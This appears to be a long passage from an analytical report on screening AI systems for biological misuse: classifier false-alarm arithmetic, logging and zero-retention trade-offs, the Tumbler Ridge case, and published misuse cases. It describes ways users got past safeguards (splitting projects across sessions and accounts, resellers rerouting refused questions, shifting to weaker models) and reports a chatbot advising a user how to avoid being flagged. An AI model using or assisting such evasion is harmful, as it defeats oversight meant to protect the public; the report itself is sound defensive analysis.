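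It is also very hard to measure how well such a screen works. Experts can write dangerous questions to test a chatbot's classifier, but testing a screen for novel threats would require novel sequences confirmed to be dangerous, which nobody should make. Researchers can use harmless proteins as stand-ins, but they would have to assume that the results carry over to dangerous ones.

Some tools return a score instead of a sequence, such as a prediction of how well a mutated protein will bind. A score can't be compared with a database, so the host has to screen what the user submits. For all these reasons, Feldman and colleagues' idea of asking about the user's project after a match suits biological tools better than automatic blocking does.

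### Ten malicious users in a million

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 are malicious, and its classifier has 95% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate. It would flag 9 or 10 of the malicious users and about 5,000 innocent ones, so only about one in 530 flagged users would be malicious.

A second classifier, with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, then examines everyone the first one flagged. About 50 innocent users and 8 or 9 malicious ones remain, so roughly one in seven of those still flagged is malicious. Human reviewers could handle a list of that length, but overall recall has dropped from 95% to 85.5%.

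*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on using language models to test computer systems for weaknesses, gives the general formula. Each classifier's recall is divided by its false positive rate to get its likelihood ratio, here 190 for one and 90 for the other. Multiplying the starting odds of about 1 to 100,000 by both ratios gives odds of 0.171, or a probability of about 15%.

As with two checks on the same applicant, the multiplication is valid only if the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Suppose that in 10% of the cases the first classifier gets wrong, the second automatically repeats the error. About 545 innocent users would then remain flagged instead of 50, and only one flagged user in 65 would be malicious. *Agentic Security* notes that two versions of the same model with different prompts tend to fail on the same inputs. Anthropic's probe may help, because Cunningham and colleagues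 found that its scores on attacks agreed less closely with a conventional classifier's than two conventional classifiers' scores agreed with each other. OpenAI trains its model's refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce shared mistakes. Still, the topic that most models in BioTIER answered shows that even systems from different companies can share a weakness.

The example counts users, but real classifiers judge each exchange, so a user's chance of being falsely flagged grows with every query. At Anthropic's rate of 0.05% per query, someone who sent 10 harmless queries would have about a 0.5% chance of being falsely flagged at least once, the same as in the example. After 200 queries, the chance would be nearly 10%. These calculations assume that errors are spread evenly, but in practice the errors fall mainly on people who work in biology.

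A tier for verified users changes the calculation because it removes them from the public pool. Suppose 20,000 of the million users are life scientists who account for 4,000 of the 5,000 false flags. The provider verifies them and gives them a looser first classifier, with 50% recall and a 2% false positive rate. One of the ten malicious users also gets verified. The second classifier stays the same for everyone.

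| | Innocent, flagged at first stage | Malicious, flagged at first stage | Innocent, left after second stage | Malicious, left after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in one tier | 5,000 | 9.50 | 50 | 8.55 |
| Public tier without the scientists | 1,000 | 8.55 | 10 | 7.70 |
| Verified tier | 400 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.45 |

The provider now flags 14 innocent people instead of 50 and catches almost as many malicious users. In the public tier, more than 40% of the remaining flags are correct. Reviewers could also compare the few flagged scientists' queries with the projects they described when they applied. But the gain depends on the vetting. If five of the ten malicious users got into the verified tier, the provider would catch only 6 or 7 overall, and those it missed in that tier would be using the more permissive system.

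No provider knows how many of its users are malicious. If one user in the million were malicious, instead of ten, the single-tier list would still contain 50 innocent people and, on average, less than one malicious user. That would be tolerable if a flag only sent a question to a weaker model, but such a list would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

### A purpose spread over many queries

A user can split a harmful project into requests that a legitimate researcher might also make. In its assessment of cyber security threats, OpenAI describes the danger of a user combining permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. The same could happen in biology, and a classifier that checks each exchange separately would have nothing to flag.

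Suppose a malicious user is 1.5 times as likely as an innocent one to ask each question in such a project. One question is then very weak evidence, but twenty together would multiply the odds that the user is malicious by about 3,300. That would raise odds of 1 in 100,000 to a probability of about 3%, enough to justify a closer look. If the user spread the questions evenly over four accounts, each account's odds would rise less than eightfold, and none would stand out. The figure of 3,300 is also too high, because it treats the questions as independent, when a vaccine researcher working on one project might well ask all twenty.

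OpenAI worries less about a single biology answer getting past one layer of its safeguards, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. This is sensible if each question looks dangerous and has an independent chance of being caught. A screen that caught only half of such questions would then let ten in a row through about once in 1,000 attempts. But a person who finds one way past a screen can use it again, so the chances are not independent.

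Companies have started to use an account's history in screening. When an account reaches certain risk thresholds, OpenAI gives it a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter setting for high-risk situations. At that setting, the model declines a wider range of dual-use biology requests, and 97.7% of its responses were safe in OpenAI's tests. *Know Your Scientist* proposes similar tracking over months for users of biological tools.

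No published test seems to measure how much access to a user's earlier sessions improves a biology monitor. The closest evidence is Anthropic's finding that screening the question and answer together halved the rate of serious bypasses, which shows the value of context within one exchange. OpenAI has a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and tested Astra with it on conversations about self-harm and violence. The company reports significant gains, though the new model could account for some or all of them. SecureBio plans to add longer conversations to BioTIER.

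A proper test would run a monitor on two kinds of account history: harmless stand-ins for a dangerous project split across queries, and the real work of consenting biologists. It would compare what the monitor flags with and without access to earlier queries. The biologists' work is essential because access to the full history can increase false alarms as well as detections of dangerous patterns.

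Memory also requires the provider to know which queries belong together. Some requests through OpenAI's API carry no lasting conversation identifier, so OpenAI's monitor for misbehaving AI agents can check each one but can't link them into a sequence. A company that builds a product on the API may also have thousands of customers behind one account. OpenAI lets the company attach an identifier for each customer, which makes it possible to restrict one person without cutting off the rest. Without these identifiers, one person's twenty questions are mixed in with everyone else's.

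## What is logged, who can read it, and what follows a flag

A provider can connect a series of questions from one person only if it stores the questions and records who asked them. But it then holds its customers' unpublished research, which many customers won't accept.

### What a useful record contains

| Field | What an investigator can establish from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Which person or organisation held the account, and whether two accounts had the same holder | Who was at the keyboard, if someone stole the login |
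| Time | The order of events, such as whether a query came before a DNA order | What the user did between sessions |
| Query | What the user wanted and how much they already knew | Why they wanted it |
| Output | What help the user received, if any | Whether they used it, and whether it worked |
| Model version | Which capabilities the user had access to | Changes to the safeguards around the same model |
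| Tool calls | What the model did besides answering, such as running code or searching a database | What happened inside tools that other companies run |
| Classifier result | Whether the provider had a warning, and when | Whether anyone looked at it |
| Reviewer's decision | Who judged the flag, when, and on what grounds | Whether the judgement was right |

Without logged outputs, an investigator could not tell whether the model refused a user or gave them full instructions. The log should also record which safeguards were running, because companies adjust them after release.

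According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the logs it keeps to monitor abuse of its API may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Users are harder to identify when another company builds a product on a provider's API. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* lets that company decide whether to pass on an identifier for each user, and recommends scrambling the identifiers first. Anthropic can then see that the same person sent two queries, but it needs the other company's help to learn who that person is.

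Tool calls are particularly important in biology, where a chatbot may pass work to a specialised model. Claude Science, Anthropic's research application, runs on the customer's computers. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* explains that each request to Claude includes the conversation so far, along with files Claude has read, code and results. But jobs that a scientist sends to an outside scientific model go there directly. Anthropic's log could therefore show that Claude helped set up a protein design job, and include any results Claude read afterwards, but omit some of the designs.

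### From a log to an audit trail

An audit trail must be complete, tamper-evident, and readable by someone other than the person it describes.

Claude Science is an example of logging with gaps. Enterprise customers can get read-only transcripts of their researchers' sessions and keep them for six years by default, which is long enough for most investigations. But the feature is still in beta, and it doesn't capture sessions in organisations that have switched on the settings for US medical privacy law.

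A complete log can also be deleted too soon. Hong and colleagues ran an eight-week laboratory trial, and if log entries had been kept for only 30 days, those from almost the first half would have been gone by the end. The log would cover even less of a slower project, or of one discovered a year later.

To protect a log against alteration, a provider can add to each entry a short mathematical fingerprint of the previous one. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The provider also needs to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else, because an insider could otherwise recalculate the fingerprints to hide a change.

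Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) describes a log of each time one of the company's reviewers opens a customer's stored conversations. Reviewers cannot edit or suppress this log. It protects customers from prying staff, but it doesn't show an outsider that the stored conversations are complete.

Claude Science stores conversations on each researcher's own computer, where most of Anthropic's data controls don't apply, according to Anthropic's *What's not available yet*. A researcher with something to hide could delete them, so Anthropic's own logs of calls to its models are better evidence for as long as Anthropic keeps them.

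### Why customers object to storage

A drug company may ask a model about a compound it hasn't patented yet or about a patient's bad reaction to a trial medicine. If the supplier stores those conversations, they could also leak from its systems, and its staff might read them.

Some firms also face legal limits on who may see certain material. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists drug-safety reports as an example. Customers told the company that adding a supplier with access to sensitive data meant notifying their own clients and updating contracts. They accepted that someone should review suspicious activity, but many wanted one of their own employees to do it.

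These customers prefer zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their queries and outputs after answering. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it as standard for its most capable models, which it calls covered models, and required 30 days of storage instead. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company expected the change to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. On 19 August OpenAI announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would continue to offer zero retention, with a new monitoring system designed to work alongside it. Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September.

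### What detection survives under each arrangement

According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the covered models now range from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The table lists the main terms for business customers who use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through an API.

| Arrangement | Where conversations stay | Who can read them | What monitoring remains |
|---|---|---|---|
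| Anthropic, covered models | With Anthropic or the cloud provider for 30 days; flagged content for up to 2 years | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after a flag | Patterns across requests, with human review |
| Anthropic, zero retention | Nowhere after the answer, except flagged content for up to 2 years | Nobody at Anthropic, unless there is a flag or a legal duty | Screening of each exchange |
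| Anthropic, customer-held storage | In the customer's cloud account for 30 days | The customer | Automated scans for patterns; Anthropic gets alerts without the content |
| OpenAI, default | With OpenAI for up to 30 days, or longer if necessary to prevent harm | OpenAI | Patterns across requests, with human review |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Nowhere after the answer, with an exception for suspected child abuse images | Nobody at OpenAI, with the same exception | Screening of each exchange |
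| OpenAI, zero retention with the new monitoring | In storage the customer controls | The customer | Automated checks for patterns; OpenAI sees the type and severity of an alert |

Under zero retention, real-time classifiers still run, so a provider can block a plainly dangerous question, but it cannot link questions that look harmless separately. Storing conversations for 30 days restores that ability, though someone who spread a project over several months could still keep most of it outside that window.

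Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's system for customer-held storage, the customer keeps the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, occasionally scans the stored data for about 15 minutes at a time, Metz reports. When it finds suspicious conversations, it creates a "safety case" containing their reference numbers, the type of harm and the status of the case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reads those conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

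This should work well against an outsider who steals an honest customer's login, because the customer knows its employees and has a strong reason to stop the intruder. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, so monitoring over time is especially useful. The monitoring could also expose a rogue employee.

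Customer-held storage works much less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. A front company would receive the alert about its own misuse and could tell Anthropic that the work was legitimate. Anthropic could still investigate or end the company's access, but it would have trouble checking the explanation without the conversations. An outside investigator would need the customer's keys to read them. This weakness is serious for biology because Anthropic has caught state-backed research groups asking for worrying help. Providers could limit it by offering customer-held storage only to organisations they have vetted thoroughly.

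A customer's reviewers may also lack the right expertise. A bank's security team can recognise a stolen password but is unlikely to know whether a series of virology questions is dangerous. A vaccine company's biosafety staff could judge the questions better than most people at Anthropic, if the alert reaches them.

While Anthropic built the new system, it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, an arrangement it had called insufficient against the most sophisticated misuse. This began in September and lasted almost three months, until the public beta opened on 23 November. Anthropic keeps Claude Science users' requests to covered models for 30 days and offers them neither zero retention nor customer-held storage, so the application designed for scientists has stronger central monitoring than many corporate accounts.

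OpenAI's monitoring system divides the information in much the same way, and OpenAI can use the limited signal it receives to decide whether to act against an account. It also reserves the right to withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models if necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its reviewers can then read any content its classifiers flag. OpenAI's terms promise the customer written notice before this happens, which is fair to honest companies but would also warn a dishonest one that reviewers could soon read its flagged content.

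According to Metz, OpenAI is also testing a way to hide prompts and answers from the company even during processing. Automated screening could still work if it ran inside the protected system, but staff would have to rely on it almost entirely. In announcing their monitoring systems, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported how much misuse the automated scans miss compared with a system that lets the provider's own staff read flagged content.

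### Analysing usage without reading conversations

Providers can also monitor usage in aggregate. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* lists two of Anthropic's methods, privacy-preserving traffic analysis and hierarchical summarisation. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises individual interactions and then combines the summaries, so that staff can read an overview instead of the conversations themselves. Anthropic uses it to detect large-scale harms such as influence operations, in which many accounts push the same message.

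A provider could use aggregate analysis to learn that questions about a certain laboratory technique have tripled in a month, or that a classifier is blocking many people who appear to be students. Neither finding requires anyone to read a particular scientist's work.

Summarizing conversations by topic is poorly suited to finding one dangerous person. Suppose a system protects privacy by reporting only topics that appear in at least 1,000 conversations. A lone user's 200 conversations about one project would not appear as a separate topic. The system might include them under a heading such as "questions about viruses", where they would look ordinary. A lower threshold would reveal more, but a summary of three conversations from one laboratory could disclose its unpublished project almost as clearly as the conversations themselves.

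Summaries can also omit the detail that matters. A summary such as "The user asked for help improving a vaccine protein" could describe thousands of harmless conversations and one harmful one. To act on a suspicious summary, the provider has to trace it to an account and usually read the text, which raises the confidentiality problem again. Aggregate methods also need conversations to analyse, so under strict zero retention a provider would have to extract any summary before deleting the text.

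### From a flag to a ban

The provider can have a person review a flagged conversation, but the user may notice an effect sooner. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 passed flagged requests to a weaker model and showed users a message when it switched, though customers could have it refuse instead. A visible switch is fairer to honest scientists, who might otherwise trust a worse answer, but it also lets dishonest users learn which questions get flagged.

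Anthropic's published penalties include warnings, suspensions and account terminations. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the totals for the first half of 2026, and an earlier edition gives those for the previous six months.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
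| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Successful appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, but we can learn very little about scientific misuse from the figures because they cover every policy, including the rules on which countries Anthropic serves. They also count accounts, and one person can hold many. More users, a wave of fake registrations or better detection could each have produced much of the rise. The total of 11.4 million would look the same whether zero, 100 or 500 of the bans were for biological misuse.

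The appeals tell us more about mistaken bans. About the same share of banned users appealed in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Either Anthropic wrongly banned more people or its reviewers became more willing to reverse bans. Most banned users never appealed, so the number of wrong bans could be well above 42,000.

Anthropic could publish more useful figures, as it already does for child safety. The July edition lists 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and shows how many came from each detection method. A similar table for biology would give the number of accounts flagged by classifiers, examined by reviewers, banned for biological misuse, and reported to a government. The numbers might be so small that Anthropic would need to round them to avoid tipping off anyone under investigation.

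A ban protects the public only if the person can't easily return or go elsewhere. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which summarises an OpenAI policy post, mentions banning a user's other accounts and taking steps to detect new ones. Procedures for notifying other developers are much less established, and Anthropic does not include such notice in its list of penalties. Public threat reports help competitors recognise a technique, but may not help them recognise a banned user.

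Whether a company reports a user to the authorities depends heavily on the subject. US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps suspect images for review even under zero retention. If a user is suspected of working on a biological weapon, it is largely up to the company whether to call the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. She had used ordinary ChatGPT, and the danger was gun violence rather than scientific misuse. The case is still useful for studying how a company decides whether to call the police, because much is public about what OpenAI knew and did.

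*Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI found her account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, through systems that look for misuse, including the "furtherance of violent activities". Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees wanted to tell the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Israel National News. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) until after the shooting.

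At the time, OpenAI's standard for calling the police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). The company concluded that the account did not meet it. OpenAI also defended a high threshold on the grounds that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm highly critical of the company. The concern is reasonable, but this user's conversations had alarmed some of OpenAI's staff.

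The Canadian government summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa and threatened legislation. On 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, sent a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI. The Logic quotes her admission that OpenAI would report the same account under its new rules. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, the company had revised its criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Global News asked when the new criteria had taken effect and got no answer. The date matters because if OpenAI changed the criteria before the shooting, it could have reconsidered its June decision in time.

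OpenAI still requires an imminent and credible risk but now interprets it more broadly. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, reviewers can recognise such a risk even if the user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, Solomon also said OpenAI would re-examine old cases under the new standard, but the company did not specifically confirm this at first. By September, his office said OpenAI had undertaken such a review and was in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre, but that it was too early to call the measures sufficient.

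The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* relays a report by the magazine Mother Jones that she then used a second account, where the chatbot discussed violence with her and advised her on how to avoid another flag. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on that report. If it is accurate, banning the account OpenAI knew was dangerous left her using one it was not watching.

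Nobody can be sure that a call to the police would have prevented the attack, though the government of British Columbia claims in a lawsuit that one call could have, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Local police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. A report might have persuaded officers who knew her history to act again, or it might have told them little new. The case also became known because it ended in violence. OpenAI's review of old cases could show how many similar accounts it had flagged without any violence following, which anyone setting a threshold for reporting to the police would need to know.

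An imminence test would suit biology even less well. A person planning a shooting may be days away from it, while someone trying to make a pathogen could need months of laboratory work and might never mention a victim. By the time the danger was imminent, the person would already have the pathogen. A better threshold would consider how serious the harm could be, along with evidence of intent and access to a laboratory or materials. A biologist would also review each case before any report, since most flagged users are likely to be innocent.

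The case also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to get access to logs. The RCMP said every company it had asked for information had complied. But according to British Columbia's attorney general, OpenAI refused to show provincial officials the conversations. The province's privacy commissioner first asked for information about them in February, opened an investigation in June and ordered OpenAI to produce it in September. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked a court to review that order. An API provider that kept logs for 30 days would have deleted such conversations long before the order, unless it had flagged them or had a legal duty to keep them.

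## Misuse cases that monitoring has caught and missed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help someone develop a biological weapon. It does not name the researchers, their institutions or their countries, and it does not claim that any of the researchers intended harm. In every case, someone had got around the rules on which countries may use Claude. Claude gave at least some help in all five cases, despite headlines saying that Anthropic had blocked the work.

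### A blocked grant application

Leong also describes the May 2026 grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya. Such research alters an organism to give it a new or enhanced property, and this project aimed to make the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. One of Anthropic's biology classifiers stopped every exchange linked to the application. Anthropic investigated further because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute.

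The investigators traced the request to a reseller that was giving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude from countries that Anthropic does not serve. The reseller used a service with zero data retention, which hid its customers' conversations. But its developers also used Claude for their own work through accounts without that protection, where they mentioned academic customers who disliked having questions blocked. Much of what Anthropic knows about the business probably comes from those accounts, and a more careful operator would have left less evidence.

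The developers had also arranged to send a competitor's model any questions that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic didn't name the other model or say whether it answered. It is therefore unknown how the well-documented block on Claude affected the research.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay network, and shared its findings with governments and the affected AI companies. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities, and its customers could still reach Claude through partners that kept no data. The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this change. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit its later write-ups. Anthropic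 was still banning related accounts when it published the report.

The ban was a minor setback for this operator because it could open a new consumer account without proving much about itself. It would have been a bigger setback in a trusted access programme, where the operator would have needed another convincing institution to get back in.

Anthropic cites this abuse of zero retention as a reason for providers to keep some data. The case supports that, because retained conversations exposed the platform. But Anthropic had its own unpopular storage rule to defend, and outsiders can't examine the logs.

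### Thousands of messages to weaker models

Also in May, Anthropic found that a researcher was using Claude to plan experiments on highly pathogenic bird flu, including on how the virus adapts to mammals. This type of bird flu has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but does not yet spread efficiently between people. The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while hiding their location and identity. Anthropic does not explain what first drew its attention to the researcher.

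All the messages went to Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, to Claude Haiku 4.5. Both were in the company's weakest class of models and had lighter safeguards. Claude helped design studies, analyse data, choose between experiments and edit text. The plan was at a very early stage, although the research group probably already had samples of the virus.

Anthropic counts this as a partial success because classifiers on its stronger models block such work, which it says pushed the researcher towards weaker ones. It judged the help mostly clerical. That is plausible for these two models, but the judgment rests on the company's own reading of the messages. Anthropic describes no blocked attempts by this researcher on a stronger model, so price or habit could partly explain the choice.

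If Anthropic is right, the tiers made each answer less useful but did not stop the project. They also gave the company time, because weeks of access to a weak model did less damage than weeks of access to a strong one would have. This protection will shrink as the cheapest models improve, unless their safeguards improve too.

### Work that no classifier stopped

A third user drafted a complete grant application with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour. It proposed research on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox and mpox, at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and fallback options. The classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to learn how to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

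The account appeared to belong to one customer, but more than a dozen used it, exchanging tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Investigators traced its logins to infrastructure shared with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Anthropic banned this account too, but only after the customer had the application.

Opus 5 is also the fallback for biology questions flagged on Fable 5. This case shows that it can still do substantial work for a professional virologist, so scientists whose questions move to it may lose less than they would expect from a fallback.

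The other two projects concerned toxins that cannot spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom components and then a system that generated improved versions of them. The goal was new painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered molecules that act on targets linked to paralysis. Another researcher redesigned several toxins on a computer, mostly for stated medical purposes, and wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude. The second researcher also told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague. Both projects had state support. Anthropic does not say which models the two researchers used or for how long, though the second wrote more than one quarterly report, which implies at least a few months of use.

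Anthropic's biology classifier hardly interfered with either project, which the company says is by design. The classifier is meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were experts working on new molecules. Anthropic banned them in May for breaking its country rules, so a scientist in a permitted country could presumably have done the same work without interruption.

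The company concludes that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only through trusted access programmes. The toxin cases are weak evidence for that, because a programme that checked only for a real affiliation might have admitted these state-supported scientists.

### About 35 research efforts in 30 days

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. It described most of them as "ordinary civilian science" and said some had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips used much stronger wording in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, saying that all of them involved potentially concerning activity.

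If "most" means more than half, at most 17 of the 35 had dual-use potential, and the number could be as low as two or three. Many vaccine projects have dual-use potential, so it does not amount to misuse. The review does suggest that scientists at these institutions use Claude for sensitive biology fairly regularly, because several different projects turned up in a single month.

Multiplying the monthly figure by twelve would not give a reliable annual total, because the same project could appear in every month. Anthropic also gives no total for the users or conversations it searched, so nobody can turn the 35 into a rate. The review covered only activity that the company could link to these institutions, so it does not measure how often anyone else does such work, and it would have missed people who successfully hid their employer.

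### Was it weapons research?

Outside experts disagree sharply about what the cases mean. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, told Gounder that it is impossible to determine whether or how the research was connected to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already circulate in parts of the world, so scientists have good reasons to study them. He added that armies, including the American one, pay for research on infections that could harm their troops. To judge a project, he would want to know the researcher's publications, the institution's ties, who funded the work, and whether the country has an active weapons programme.

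Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, considers many, perhaps all, of the experiments to be basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*, a Greek account that draws on reporting in *Science*.

Two experts who reviewed Anthropic's report before its release were far more alarmed. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, described them as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly seeking help with pathogens. Both statements go further than Anthropic's evidence, which shows sensitive research and concealment but not a weapons programme.

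The most important argument is about concealment. In *Anthropic Park 2*, an essay for the group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson says the sceptics ignore that the users in all five cases hid who they were, which he thinks conscientious scientists would not do. But Anthropic does not serve the users' countries, so anyone there who uses Claude has to hide their location, whether they design vaccines or weapons. An expert who spoke anonymously to Gounder made much the same point. Hiding a location is therefore very weak evidence of intent.

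The vague progress reports are harder to dismiss, because a country ban doesn't explain why someone would obscure which toxin they were working on. They could have been hiding work on a weapon or just being cautious about unpublished results, and the published account doesn't have enough detail to tell which.

In an earlier essay, *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson also infers a hidden agenda from how quickly the chikungunya users came back after the ban. But it was the reseller that came back, and it had paying customers to keep. Its persistence is stronger evidence of demand for Claude than of what the virologists wanted to do with it.

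Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the chikungunya research, but finds it concerning that a military institution was doing it. Anthropic chose to act despite this uncertainty because a missed attack could be so severe. That is a reasonable basis for closing an account, but a public accusation would need much stronger evidence, which supports the decision to name nobody. Anthropic adds that identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm.

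But anonymity prevents outsiders from making the checks Koblentz describes. Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting a few independent biologists examine the conversations in confidence and publish how many of the five they found suspicious. Weber and Monarez read the report in advance, but that is not the same as examining the evidence behind it.

Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel examples, so they are probably more worrying than typical flagged research.

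Even if some of the work was sinister, Claude may have contributed little to it. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, said that someone could have managed every case he saw without AI, although he thinks AI puts such protocols within reach of more people, Wain-Hobson reports. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who has advised Anthropic but had no part in the report, warns that people may be overestimating how useful current models are for misuse, according to Dnews. She still wants companies to keep publishing real cases. The orthopoxvirus application is the best evidence that Claude gave practical help, because an hour is very little time for a complete grant proposal, but saving a skilled scientist some writing is far from making a weapon possible.

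Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases but wrote that "those efforts were voluntary". Another company could find similar activity and not disclose it. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons development.

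Anthropic reports no arrests or charges from the biology cases. Most research on viruses is not a crime, and breaking Anthropic's country rules may not be one where these scientists work.

### Missiles, drones and explosives

Other cases in Anthropic's report involve clearer harmful intent, which makes it easier to see how the controls perform. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group spread the work over separate sessions and got enough help to continue. It test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. Anthropic then banned the accounts it could link to the group, but the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

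The same weakness appeared in a hacking case from Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the user divided a project into smaller tasks. These cases come from weapons engineering and computer crime, so the failure rates may not apply to biology, but they confirm that people use this tactic and that it sometimes works.

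Even the full history of a single account can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team building software for a swarm of attack drones, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. In a separate case, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with military uses, and each price request or tender document looked mundane by itself.

A University of Cambridge study published in July 2026 found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and that they used AI tools for tasks including designing explosive devices, The Irish Times reported. These findings came from academic researchers, so they don't depend on what companies choose to publish. They don't prove that the companies' monitoring failed, because the companies could have noticed the militants and acted without announcing it.

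### Resellers and copied models

Resellers like the one behind the chikungunya request have many customers besides scientists. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI companies of using such networks, or data bought from them, for unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
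| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two are SenseTime, which allegedly bought records of conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly ran a reseller through a shell company. Anthropic, which competes with all seven, made the attributions itself. McPhillips reports that Moonshot declined to comment to CNN.

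If the figures are roughly right, banning accounts does little to stop a well-organised network. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them before banning them, so that it can remove them together. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity, and bans those who fail.

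Resellers also make query logs less reliable about who asked what. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some customers' questions to Claude without telling the customers. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage and believed they were using Moonshot's model. Anthropic's log would tie such a question to a fraudulent account, so an investigator would need the reseller's records to identify who typed it. Stolen credentials also make it harder to tell who asked a question. In one criminal case, hackers used a stolen API key for about three weeks.

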